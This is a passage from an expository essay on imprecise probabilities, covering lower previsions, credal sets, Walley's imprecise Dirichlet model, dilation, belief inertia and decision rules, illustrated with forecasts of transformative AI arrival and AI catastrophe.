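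Natural extension also corrects incoherent prices. If our forecaster had asked for at least $60 before selling the 2030 ticket, natural extension would have lowered that to $40. Miranda gives the example of a game-show contestant who wants more than 6,000 euros for a prize, although his other prices imply that he should sell it for anything above 5,000. If the starting prices lead to a sure loss, however, they can't be corrected, because the formula gives an infinite price for every gamble, much as any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

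The result is always the least committal one. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) states that if the starting prices are coherent, no coherent way of pricing the remaining gambles gives any of them a smaller lower prevision than this result does. A forecaster may have grounds for tighter bounds, but only from a further judgement.

### Lower previsions and credal sets

The forecaster's three judgements can also be read as conditions on probability functions. Those that meet all three form a triangle with these corners:

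| Corner | By 2030 | 2031–2040 | Later or never | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The triangle is her credal set, and the smallest and largest numbers in each column are the bounds that natural extension gave. To price a gamble with several payoffs, one calculates its expected value at each corner. A contract that pays $100 for arrival by 2030, $50 for arrival from 2031 to 2040 and nothing otherwise has expected values of $15, $45 and $60. She will buy it for up to $15 and sell it for $60 or more.

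The lower envelope theorem guarantees that this always works. Let M be the set of all probability functions under which every gamble she has priced has an expected value at least as high as her buying price. Her lower prevision is coherent if and only if, for each of those gambles,

L(f) = min over P in M of the expected value of f under P

So coherent lower previsions are the lower bounds of credal sets, and taking the minimum expectation over a credal set always gives coherent prices. No probability function satisfies the bounds 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, so M is empty, which also shows that these bounds lead to a sure loss.

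The theorem removes the suspicion that a credal set's committee of probability functions is only a metaphor. A person could reach the same position without thinking about sets, by deciding which bets she would accept and making those decisions consistent. The theorem also lets a defender of imprecise credences use de Finetti's argument to support her own view. Each probability function in the set obeys the rules of probability, and her prices as a whole can't be turned into a certain loss.

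Lower and upper probabilities for propositions lose part of this information. The probability function with 0.4 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.5 for c lies within the forecaster's bounds for every proposition about the three periods, but it contradicts her judgement that b is at least as probable as a. Someone who knew only those bounds would conclude that she wants to be paid $30 to take the swap, when in fact she takes it for nothing. Lower probabilities for propositions, unlike precise ones, don't determine the price of every gamble, so Walley begins with gambles and treats probabilities of propositions as a special case.

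Prices lose some information too. Two credal sets lead to the same prices if they have the same minimum and maximum expected value for every gamble, and adding all weighted averages of a set's members never changes those values. But averaging can destroy independence. Suppose one committee member gives 0.2 to each of two propositions, another gives 0.6 to each, and both treat the propositions as independent. They assign 0.04 and 0.36 respectively to both propositions being true. The equal mixture gives 0.4 to each proposition and 0.2 to both being true, but independence would require 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Miranda lists several definitions of independence for credal sets that are equivalent for precise probabilities but not for imprecise ones. A forecaster who multiplies ranges for successive steps towards a catastrophe has to decide which definition she is using.

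Two older theories are special cases of this framework. Shafer's belief functions spread a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities, and the lower number for a proposition is the total weight on the sets that guarantee it. The forecaster's bounds have this form, with 0.1 on a, 0.1 on b, 0.2 on c, 0.3 on "b or c" and 0.3 on all three together. Her lower number for arrival by 2040 is then 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, as before. Dubois and Prade's possibility measures are more restrictive, because they require the upper number for "A or B" to equal the larger of the upper numbers for A and for B. The forecaster's bounds don't meet this requirement, since her upper numbers are 0.4 and 0.7 for the two earlier periods but 0.8 for their union. Walley's main objection to Shafer's theory is to its rule for combining separate bodies of evidence, which he finds reasonable only under further assumptions about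 how the bodies of evidence are related.

### Bounds from counted evidence

Coherence constrains how the lower and upper probabilities relate to each other but doesn't supply initial values. In *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), Walley proposed a method for obtaining them when the evidence consists of repeated trials. His example is a bag of marbles whose contents are completely unknown. Someone draws blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and the problem is to find the probability that the next marble is red.

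A standard Bayesian answer uses a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the unknown proportions of the colours. It has two settings. One is the probability t of red before any draws, and the other is a number s that measures how many draws the initial opinion is worth. After N draws, n of them red, the probability of red is

(n + s × t) / (N + s)

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model keeps s fixed and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. The result is a credal set whose bounds for the next draw are

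[ n / (N + s), (n + s) / (N + s) ]

Before any draws, the interval runs from 0 to 1. After one red marble in six draws, with s = 2, it runs from 0.125 to 0.375, which agrees with a software example by Chel Hee Lee. The width is s / (N + s), so it halves from its initial value after s draws.

Walley's main reason for the model is that its answer doesn't depend on how one lists the colours. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary draw to each category, gives red a probability of 2/8 if the categories are "red" and "not red", 2/9 if they are red, blue and green, and 2/10 with an extra category for other colours. Dividing red into many shades pushes the figure towards 1. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, reviews the usual Bayesian rules for representing ignorance and finds that none has all the desirable properties. The lists of years in the previous section had the same problem,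 which Walley's model avoids by giving every period a range from 0 to 1 until there are data.

The case that matters for catastrophes is an event that has not yet happened. With no events in 8 trials and s = 2, the interval for the next trial is [0, 2/10] = [0, 0.2]. The upper bound depends heavily on s:

| s | No events in 8 trials | One event in 6 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.11 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
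| 2 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.38 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.33 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.56 | 0.06 to 0.69 |

If s is close to 0, a single red marble makes red almost certain on the next draw. If s is very large, we learn almost nothing even from a lot of data. Bernard recommends setting s to 1 or 2. With s = 1, the interval includes some of the common Bayesian answers, and the two extreme priors reproduce the upper and lower confidence limits of classical statistics. He found new arguments for s = 2 when there are many categories, but in 2006 he considered the choice of s unsettled.

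Another way to choose s is to decide how fast the range should shrink. If one trial should halve the range, s must be 1. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) applies the halving rule to a comparison of two unknown quantities and gets s ≈ 0.41, but acknowledges that this way of choosing s is subjective.

Engineers have faced the problem of events with no record in practice. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, consider a system with four redundant components. In 36 recorded failures, one component failed alone 35 times, two failed together once, and three or four never failed together. The analyst starts with an upper probability of 0.015 that a failure involves exactly three components. With s = 2, this falls to about 0.0008 after the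 36 observations, a drop that Troffaes and colleagues consider far too quick.

Their remedy is to let s range from 1 to 10, which leaves the upper probability at about 0.003. They choose both ends of the range by asking about imaginary data. For the upper end, they ask how many single failures in a row the analyst would want to see before halving her upper probability of a multiple failure, and the answer is perhaps ten. For the lower end, they ask how many multiple failures it would take to halve her lower probability of a single failure, and the answer is perhaps one. An AI forecaster can similarly ask how many uneventful years should halve her upper probability of a catastrophe. The data can't supply the answer, because it is a judgement about how cautious to be.

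Large samples don't always narrow the gap between lower and upper probabilities either. Bernard considers an event that has not occurred in 100 trials and asks for the probability that its chance is at most 1 in 1,000. Even with s = 1, the lower and upper probabilities differ by 0.905. A run of 100 trials without the event is likely whether its chance is 1 in 1,000 or far smaller.

For the arrival of transformative AI, the harder question is what counts as a trial. Suppose a forecaster counts each year from 2019 to 2026 as a trial, eight in all, with no arrival. Her upper probability is 0.2 for arrival in 2027 and 0.76 for arrival by the end of 2035. Counting quarters instead of years barely changes the result, since 32 empty quarters give 0.21 for the next four. But if she starts counting in 1957, she has 70 empty years, and her upper probability for arrival by the end of 2035 falls to 0.21.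 The lower probability is 0 in every case. The model also assumes that the order of the trials carries no information, which is hard to accept for a technology that improves from year to year. It suits repeated failures of similar machines much better than the first arrival of something new.

### Are the end points too exact?

In the previous section's lottery, the imprecise believer has two exact switching points instead of one, and these can look as arbitrary as a single number.

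Walley's theory has an answer because it allows the bounds to be incomplete. Miranda separates two sources of imprecision: indeterminacy, in Levi's sense, and incompleteness, where a person has not worked out all her preferences because introspection is difficult or calculation takes too long. A lower probability of 0.2 means that she is committed to buying a bet that pays $100 if the event occurs at any price below $20, but it doesn't imply that she would refuse to pay $21.

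A lower bound can therefore be lower than necessary, and an upper bound higher, without being wrong. If the forecaster thinks for another hour and finds that she would pay $24, her earlier, lower buying price was uninformative but still correct. An exact credence of 0.4 can be wrong in either direction, because it commits her to both buying at $39 and selling at $41. If she would do only one of these, the credence misdescribes her.

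The bounds in the three-period example work the same way. The upper bound of 0.4 for arrival by 2030 is exact only because it follows from her round figure of 0.2 for "later or never". If she had said 0.15, the bound would have been 0.425. One can therefore accept the bound without believing that her opinion changes in kind at 0.4.

The problem with this answer is that if wider bounds are always safer, the safest are 0 and 1, which are perfectly coherent. According to Miranda, one of the theory's open challenges is that coherence may be too weak to produce informative conclusions. To rule out needless vagueness, Walley also requires that a person's bounds fit her evidence, but there is no formula for this outside cases like the marbles.

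Those who, like Joyce, think weak evidence requires a particular range also cannot give this answer. If they report 20% to 60%, they have to mean that a lower end point of 19% would make the range too wide and one of 21% would make it too narrow, which is as exact a claim as any precise credence. The objection about end points therefore counts much more against the view that ranges are required than against the view that they are permitted.

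One might try to represent the vagueness of the end points directly. Gert de Cooman has studied a model in which one person states lower probabilities that another will find various gambles desirable. Natural extension converts these second-order judgements into an ordinary set of lower previsions, for use in reasoning and decisions. A forecaster can therefore describe her doubts about her own bounds, but she must still use definite figures when she acts on the model.

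A defender of precise credences can also call her 40% rough. But if she writes down the prices at which she would actually trade, her selling price will be higher than her buying price, and these are an upper and a lower prevision. She and a defender of imprecise credences can agree on every number and still disagree about whether an exact credence lies between the two prices.

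## How imprecise credences respond to evidence

A person with a precise credence updates it by Bayes' rule. For a credal set, the standard proposal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to apply the same rule to each probability function in the set. When the believer learns E, she drops any function that gave E a probability of 0 and replaces each remaining function P with P conditional on E.

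Walley's theory reaches the same result through betting prices. Suppose a person agrees to buy a gamble f for μ, and the deal is off if E turns out to be false. She gains f − μ if E is true and nothing otherwise. The generalized Bayes rule says that her lower prevision for f given E is the price at which this conditional deal is only just acceptable:

L(1ₑ × (f − μ)) = 0

Here 1ₑ is 1 if E is true and 0 if it is false. For each member P of her credal set, the expected gain is P(E) times the amount by which the expected value of f given E exceeds μ. If her lower probability for E is above zero, the smallest expected gain across the set is zero exactly when μ is the smallest expected value of f given E across the set. Updating each member on E therefore gives the same prices as the rule.

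### Why the interval can widen

Suppose a forecaster has a set of credence functions whose probabilities for transformative AI by the end of 2035 range from 0.1 to 0.5. She then learns something that, on every function in the set, is four times as likely if transformative AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each function's odds by four. The lowest odds go from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of 0.31, and the highest go from 1 to 4, a probability of 0.80. Her interval widens from 0.40 to 0.49, even though the evidence was good and all the functions agree on its strength.

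| How many times likelier the evidence is if transformative AI arrives | New interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.03 to 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1 (uninformative) | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.31 to 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.11 |

The highest odds are nine times the lowest in every row, because the evidence multiplies both by the same number. A ninefold difference in odds is a large difference in probability near ½ and a very small one near 0 or 1. So this interval widens if the evidence favours arrival by a factor between 1 and 9, and narrows if the evidence is stronger than that or favours non-arrival. A second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the first would bring the combined factor to 16 and make her interval narrower than it was at the start.

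This kind of widening is temporary and fairly harmless. The harder cases are those where the same evidence raises the probability under some members of the set and lowers it under others.

### Dilation

Suppose two committee members both give 10% to an AI catastrophe by the end of 2040 and 50% to a serious AI accident by the end of 2028. One thinks an accident would reveal weak safeguards, so she gives catastrophe 15% if there is an accident and 5% if there isn't. The other thinks an accident would lead to strict regulation, so she gives catastrophe 5% if there is an accident and 15% if there isn't. The believer they represent starts with a credence of exactly 10% in catastrophe. At the end of 2028, the believer's range will be 5% to 15%, whether or not there has been an accident.

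In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler define dilation as the case where the interval for a proposition lies strictly inside its new interval for every possible result of an experiment. Their standard example, taken from Walley, is a fair coin tossed twice, where the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. Each toss has probability ½ of heads. At one extreme, the second toss always matches the first, and at the other it never does. Seeing the second toss therefore widens the probability that the first landed heads from ½ to the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever way the second toss landed.

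Dilation looks much stranger when the proposition is unrelated to the coin. Let H be "this fair coin landed heads", and let A be a proposition whose probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across the members of a credal set. A and H are independent under every member. Someone who knows whether each is true now tells the believer only whether A and H have the same truth value.

Consider a member who gives A probability a. She gives "A and H are both true" 0.5 × a and "both false" 0.5 × (1 − a), so agreement has probability 0.5 whatever a is. By Bayes' rule,

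P(H | agree) = 0.5a / 0.5 = a

P(H | disagree) = 0.5(1 − a) / 0.5 = 1 − a

The believer was certain that the coin was fair and had a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads (H), while her credence in A ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. After she learns whether A and H agree, her credence in heads also ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, whichever answer she gets.

### White's coin

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White used a case of this kind to argue against imprecise credences altogether. In Mahtani's description of the case, you have no evidence about some proposition P, so your credence in it is the whole range from 0 to 1. White knows whether P is true. He paints over a fair coin, then writes whichever of "P" and "not P" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin in front of you, and it lands with "P" facing up.

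You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if P is true, so you must have the same credence in both. But a moment ago your credence was 0.5 in heads and the whole range in P. If your credence in heads widens to match P, you give up a credence based on the known chance of a fair coin after seeing only a label whose meaning you can't read. If your credence in P narrows to 0.5 instead, it would have done the same had you seen "not P". When you know beforehand that either label would take your credence to 0.5, it should be 0.5 already. White concludes that your credence in P should have been 0.5 from the beginning, in which case neither credence has to change.

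Most defenders of imprecise credences accept that your credence in heads spreads out. Joyce replied, also in 2010, that the label is evidence about how the coin landed. Suppose P is "you have just won the lottery", and you give it one chance in a million. White has then almost certainly written "P" on the tails side, so when "P" lands face up you should be nearly sure of tails. Likewise, a committee member who gives P a credence of 0.2 lowers her credence in heads to 0.2 when she sees "P", and one who gives it 0.8 raises hers to 0.8. The label is therefore relevant evidence, but you don't know in which direction, or how far, it should move your credence in heads.

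Pedersen and Wheeler think that arguments like White's equivocate about independence. If every member of a credal set treats two events as independent, learning about one moves no member's credence in the other, so there can be no dilation. In White's story, the coin is independent of P. It is not independent of the label that lands face up, except for a member who gives P exactly 0.5. The feeling that the label is irrelevant is therefore correct only for someone who already has the precise credence White recommends. (Pedersen and Wheeler also proposed general conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for dilation. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that these fail, but the reply to White doesn't depend on them.)

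Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum add that people have poor intuitions about learning an "if and only if" statement, whether their credences are precise or imprecise. For example, someone might have a precise credence of 0.9 in A and 0.5 in H, the proposition that a fair coin unrelated to A landed heads. If she learns that A is true if and only if H is true, her credence in H rises to 0.9, which can seem just as odd as the imprecise case.

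These replies seem to me to refute the charge that dilation is incoherent, but part of White's argument survives. He relies on the principle that a person who knows what her credence will be tomorrow should have that credence today. Each committee member respects this principle in the form described in the opening section. The member with a = 0.9, for example, expects to end at 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, and the average is 0.5. The believer as a whole doesn't respect it, because she knows that her range tomorrow will be 0.1 to 0.9 and still has 0.5 today. She has to say that the principle applies to the members of the set and not to the interval. Mahtani reports a related defence by Richard Bradley, who observes that the believer's credence in heads given that "P" lands face up was already imprecise before the toss. Looking only at her unconditional credence hid this.

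### Would you pay not to know?

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a person with precise credences. Suppose she can buy a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if a coin lands heads (H). With a credence of 0.5 in H, she expects to gain $10. Now suppose she has a credence of 0.9 in A and can learn whether A and H agree before deciding. If they agree, she will buy the ticket and expect to gain $50. If they disagree, she will decline. The two answers are equally likely, so before hearing the answer she expects to gain $25. Learning the answer can't lower her expected gain because she can still ignore it and buy the ticket anyway.

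The imprecise believer, whose credence in A ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, faces the same offer. Before she learns anything, every probability function in her set gives the ticket an expected gain of $10. Afterwards, whichever answer she hears, the expected values across her set range from a loss of $30 to a gain of $50. If she is cautious and judges each option by its worst expected value, she will decline the ticket. She can foresee this, so she knows in advance that the free information will cost her an expected $10. By her own standards, she should refuse the information and even pay a few dollars to avoid hearing it.

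Her loss comes from the cautious rule she uses to combine the members after they have moved apart, not from the information itself. If she acted on any single member, she would expect at least $10 with the information, and $25 if that member were the one at 0.9. If she could commit in advance to buying the ticket, she would lose nothing by listening. Whether she should be bound by such plans, and whether a cautious rule is the right one, are questions about decisions and sequences of bets.

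Others have tried to avoid the problem by using evidence selectively. Pedersen and Wheeler report that Kyburg's theory of evidential probability always uses the most precise estimate available, which rules out dilation but conflicts with updating by Bayes' rule. They also cite a proposal by Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern for determining whether updating a given hypothesis on a given item of evidence is worthwhile. A simple policy of keeping the more precise estimate would throw away good information. For example, if the believer's range for A were 0.01 to 0.02, she would stay at 0.5 for heads after hearing that A and H agree, even though every member of her set now gives heads a probability of 0.02 or less.

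Refusing to look at new evidence is easier to defend than ignoring evidence one has already seen, but it is still an unattractive policy for a forecaster. The person who gives catastrophe a 10% probability would have a reason not to find out whether there had been an accident, even though anyone relying on her forecast would want her to find out.

### Inertia

Seidenfeld and his co-authors called dilation the opposite of the long-run "merging of opinions", in which people who start far apart come to agree as they share more evidence. Stewart and Nielsen (2022), in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, object that the two phenomena involve different measures of uncertainty. Even without dilation, a credal set that starts out wide enough can fail to narrow in the long run.

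Susanna Rinard argued in 2013 that a believer who starts with the widest possible range of credences can't learn in cases where learning ought to be easy. For example, the marbles in an urn might be either all green or only one in ten green. The believer has no idea which, and her credence that all are green is (0, 1), meaning her set includes every probability strictly between 0 and 1. She draws a marble at random, looks at it and puts it back. Each time she draws, she is ten times as likely to get a green marble if all are green as she is if only one in ten is.

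Suppose we want a member who ends up with probability x after n green marbles. She needs to start with odds of x/(1 − x) divided by 10ⁿ. That is a tiny number if n is large, but it is above zero, so some member of the set starts there. Every value between 0 and 1 therefore still has its representative after any finite number of draws. The table gives the believer's lower probability that all the marbles are green, next to those of two believers who left out the most extreme priors (starting probabilities):

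| Green marbles in a row | Set is (0, 1) | Lowest prior is one in a million | Lowest prior is one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |

After nine green marbles, the believer with (0, 1) still can't say that "all green" is more likely than heads on a fair coin.

Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses a similar case from Joyce, involving a coin of unknown bias. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, nearly anyone would put the probability of heads on the next toss close to ½. Joyce's believer still has an imprecise credence of (0, 1). Almost all her committee members have moved towards ½, but there are always some who were so convinced of another value that 1,000 tosses barely affected them. This illustrates a distinction in Pedersen and Wheeler: evidence can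 leave an interval unchanged even though some members don't consider it independent of the proposition. Joyce accepts the result. "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", he writes, because learning requires some prior view about what the data would show.

One might accept that for a contrived coin, but Vallinder argues that Joyce can't limit it to such cases. Joyce wants a credal set to contain all and only the probability functions that are compatible with the evidence. This must also hold for the set a person would have with no evidence, since that set encodes her standards for interpreting whatever she learns later. Some restrictions on that set are plausible, such as that credences should match known chances or defer to known experts. But these restrict only what she should believe given that a chance has some value or that someone is an expert. They don't limit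 how likely she thinks it is that the chance has that value, so almost any contingent proposition starts at (0, 1).

Her credence also stays at (0, 1). She could narrow it by learning a chance, but she can rarely observe chances directly, and, as the coin case shows, she can't infer them from frequencies. She could infer a chance from physical symmetry if she knew which other factors were irrelevant, but that takes physical theories, and her credence in those is also (0, 1). So is her credence that a supposed expert really is one. Vallinder concludes that she will have a maximally imprecise credence in every proposition that her evidence doesn't logically settle. His example is whether a friend who loves spicy food will order a fierce curry called phaal tonight. A credence of 0.001 seems too low and 0.9 too high, but she can't exclude either.

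The conclusion is absurd, as he intends. He grants that the fault lies in Joyce's strict demand on the set, not in credal sets themselves. Joyce's rule requires the imprecise believer to include every absurdly stubborn prior in her set, while a precise believer may have such a prior but doesn't have to.

### Which priors to leave out

Using a narrower set solves the problem in the urn example, but the conclusion then depends on which limits the believer chose for the set. In the table, after six green marbles, one believer has a lower probability of 0.50 and the other 0.999, and they differ only in the limits they chose before seeing any marbles.

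For the coin, trimming the extremes is not enough. Joyce mentions, without endorsing it, the idea of keeping only members that start with a probability of heads inside some narrower interval and give every range of biases some probability. Vallinder proves that the initial interval then stays the same after any finite run of tosses. Suppose the interval is 0.2 to 0.8. One member starts at 0.75, with an opinion worth 4,000 imaginary tosses, 3,000 of them heads. After 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses, its probability of heads is 3,500/5,000 = 0.70. Members with opinions worth more imaginary tosses move less, so the set can still cover the rest of the interval.

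To make learning possible again, we have to limit the total number of imaginary tosses, as the parameter s does in Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails, but that can't be sufficient, since the member just described has a ratio of only three to one. If no member's prior counts for more than ten imaginary tosses, the range after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is only 0.495 to 0.505, even if it started at 0 to 1. But the limit of ten is a judgement about how fast to learn, and the model applies only to repeated trials.

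Another option is to set a threshold and discard every member who gave the evidence a lower probability than that. In the urn, a threshold of 0.2 eliminates everyone who gave "all green" less than 1/9, so a single green marble raises the lower probability from 0 to about 0.56. With a threshold of 0.11, the same marble raises it only to about 0.10, so the result depends heavily on the threshold. Vallinder points out two further defects. First, the result can depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and a member gives E₁ a probability of 0.4, E₂ 0.2 and both together 0.16. If E₁ comes first, she stays, because she then gives E₂ 0.4, but if E₂ comes first, she is dropped immediately. Second, the rule can eliminate everyone. A member who treats coin tosses as independent with a fixed bias gives any particular sequence of ten heads and ten tails a probability of at most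 about one in a million, so a threshold above that would eliminate every such member.

One can also attach weights to the members of the set and let evidence change the weights while the range stays the same. Vallinder finds this promising, but it faces the difficulty from the opening section. If the weights behave like probabilities, the weighted members average out to a single number, and if they don't, we need another account of what the weights mean and how to act on them.

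Castro and Hart (2019) argue in *The imprecise impermissivist's dilemma* that requiring the range to cover every credence a reasonable person could have on the evidence leads to an indefensible epistemology. The requirement also wouldn't remove the need to choose, because it would need a standard for who counts as reasonable, and whether the stubborn priors are reasonable is already in dispute.

The choice of priors affects forecasts of unprecedented events the most. Two forecasters may agree that the evidence so far is 100 times likelier if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 than if it doesn't. If one of them excluded all priors below 1% and the other excluded only those below 0.01%, their lower probabilities are now about 50% and 1%. More evidence would bring these closer together, as it does in the urn example, but they have to make their forecasts before it arrives. So an imprecise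 forecaster has to exclude some priors for reasons other than the evidence. She still assumes less than a forecaster who settles on a single prior, and that may be a good reason to prefer her method. But her range also goes beyond the evidence, so she can't object to a precise credence simply because it does.

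## How to decide with imprecise credences

A forecaster with a precise credence can choose whichever option has the highest expected utility. If she has a credal set instead, an option can have a different expected utility under each member, so she needs a rule for choosing when no option is best under every member.

Suppose a precaution lowers a forecaster's utility by 10 units and prevents a loss of 100, and her probability that the loss would otherwise occur ranges from 0.05 to 0.3. Her utility is −10 if she takes the precaution, and her expected utility is between −30 and −5 if she doesn't. Taking the precaution therefore has the higher expected utility only on the probabilities in her range that are above 0.1, and the lower expected utility on those below it.

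### Four decision rules

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the best-known rules. He first discards any option that some alternative equals or beats in every state and beats in at least one. He also assumes that a person's choice doesn't affect which state is true. In the example, the uncertain state is therefore whether the danger would strike someone unprotected, which doesn't depend on whether she takes the precaution. Four of his rules are:

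- Γ-maximin: an option is permissible if no alternative has a higher minimum expected utility.
- Interval dominance: an option is permissible unless the lowest expected utility of some alternative is above this option's highest.
- Maximality (Walley's rule): an option is permissible unless some one alternative has a higher expected utility under every member of the set.
- E-admissibility (Levi's rule): an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility, or ties for it, under at least one member.

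Under Γ-maximin she has to take the precaution, because −10 is better than −30. The other three rules permit either choice: each option is best under some members, and −10 lies inside the range from −30 to −5. (E-admissibility is a property of options. Whether rationality permits imprecise credences is a separate question.)

Interval dominance is the most permissive of the four rules. Suppose she can only choose between doing nothing and a cheap measure that costs 2 and halves the loss. The measure has an expected utility between −17 and −4.5, and it beats doing nothing under every member of her credal set, so maximality and E-admissibility require it. Interval dominance still permits her to do nothing, because the expected utility ranges of the two options overlap. Its advantage is speed, since it takes 2n calculations for n options where maximality takes n² − n, and Troffaes recommends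 it for a first pass through a long list.

Maximality and E-admissibility always permit the same choices when there are only two options, but they can permit different choices when there are three. Suppose a laboratory can afford only one of the safeguards below, and its probability that the danger will come from misuse rather than an accident ranges from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Safeguard | Value if misuse | Value if accident | Expected utility |
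|---|---|---|---|
| Against misuse | 10 | 0 | 3 to 7 |
| Against accidents | 0 | 10 | 3 to 7 |
| General | 4 | 4 | exactly 4 |

The general safeguard is maximal because neither specialised safeguard is better than it at every probability in the set. It beats the misuse safeguard if the probability of misuse is 0.3, and the accident safeguard if that probability is 0.7. But it is not E-admissible, because at every probability one of the specialised safeguards is better, with an expected value of at least 5. Γ-maximin nevertheless requires the general safeguard, because its lowest expected value is 4 and that of each specialised safeguard is 3.

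Troffaes uses a similar example to argue for E-admissibility. If the laboratory tosses a fair coin to choose between the specialised safeguards, its expected utility is 5 wherever the danger comes from. Once the coin toss counts as an option, maximality rules out the general safeguard too, and the toss is also the best option under Γ-maximin. But a laboratory that follows Γ-maximin would have trouble keeping to the result. Once the coin has selected, say, the misuse safeguard, the laboratory's worst expected utility is 3 again, and under Γ-maximin it should switch to the general one. Its choice depends on whether it evaluates the whole plan or only the next step.

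### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument against imprecise credences relies on this difference between plans and steps. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? A natural answer is a range such as 10% to 80%. Elga thinks a perfectly rational person would have an exact credence, although he leaves open whether the same evidence might allow several.

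Let H be any proposition to which someone gives that range. She cares only about money, and each dollar is worth the same to her. She knows that she will be offered bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B, and that her opinion about H won't change in between.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain if P(H) = 0.1 | Expected gain if P(H) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
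| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Anyone with a precise credence will take at least one of the bets, because A is attractive at credences below 0.6 and B at credences above 0.4. For the person with the range, each bet has positive expected value on some credences in her set and negative expected value on others. If she considers the bets one at a time, the permissive rules (interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility) let her decline A and then decline B. She would then get nothing, although she knew in advance that taking both would earn her $5. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational person would do this.

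Her mistake, if it is one, is not a sure loss in Walley's sense, because she ends up no poorer than she began. It also disappears if someone offers her both bets at once. She can then choose A, B, both or neither, and all four rules exclude "neither".

Elga considers several ways to forbid her from declining both, and rejects them all:

- She could bet as if her credence were the midpoint of her range, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to her. But if her evidence is too thin to determine a probability, it is strange that it should determine a price.
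- Declining A could narrow her credence to between 60% and 80%. By the same reasoning, a person who puts on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain without having learned anything about the weather.
- When she declines A, she could form a plan to accept B. Elga objects that B has the same consequences for her whether she has just declined A or never had the chance to take it. Since she cares only about the money, B can't be compulsory in one case and optional in the other. In his view, a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a bare rule against breaking mirrors.
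- Each refusal could be rational while the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga thinks this fails for the same reason, because her past choice would again affect whether she may decline B.

### Replies to Elga

Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend Γ-maximin, which escapes the argument if the person thinks ahead. If she declines A, she will also decline B, because B alone has a worst expected gain of −$7.50. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because both together give her $5 for certain, while A alone might have an expected loss of $5. She foresees this, so she treats the decision about A as a choice between $5 and nothing, and accepts A.

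This reply also avoids Elga's objection to plans. Thinking ahead changes her decision about A, but after declining A she would make the same decision about B as if nobody had ever offered her A. Elga (2012) concedes the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, but adds that Γ-maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, as in the dilation example.

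In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that Γ-maximin passes Elga's test for every credal set, provided the person is sure that she will remember her first choice, keep her opinion of H and choose rationally the second time. The three permissive rules fail even under these conditions. Someone who follows them can't predict whether she will accept B, since they permit either choice. If she thinks she is equally likely to accept B whatever she does about A, the prospect of B adds the same amount to the expected value of accepting A as to that of declining it. The rules then permit her to decline A, because declining has the higher expected value on the member of her credal set that gives H a probability of 0.8, and then to decline B, because the same is true of B on the member that gives H a probability of 0.1.

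The drawback of Γ-maximin is that it ranks all options. Seamus Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, considers it too precise, because one reason for having a credal set was to leave some options unranked. Elga's complaint about the midpoint also applies to Γ-maximin, since a person with a range of 10% to 80% who follows it will pay up to exactly $10 for the $100 ticket. This reply therefore answers the argument but no longer lets a person suspend judgement between options.

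Bradley describes three other proposals, which keep more of it. On Sarah Moss's view, a person identifies with one member of her set and acts on that member's probabilities. She may later identify with a different one, but rarely within the short time between A and B. Susanna Rinard holds that it is indeterminate whether the person may decline A, and likewise for B, but that she definitely may not decline both, since no member recommends that. Rohan Sud's rule requires her to avoid any first step that could lead to a sequence no member recommends, so she has to accept A. Bradley notes that this rule still fails in an older version of the problem by Peter Hammond, where either first step could lead to such a sequence. Under all three proposals, however, the person acts over the two bets just as someone with a precise credence might, and only her freedom to choose between members distinguishes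 her.

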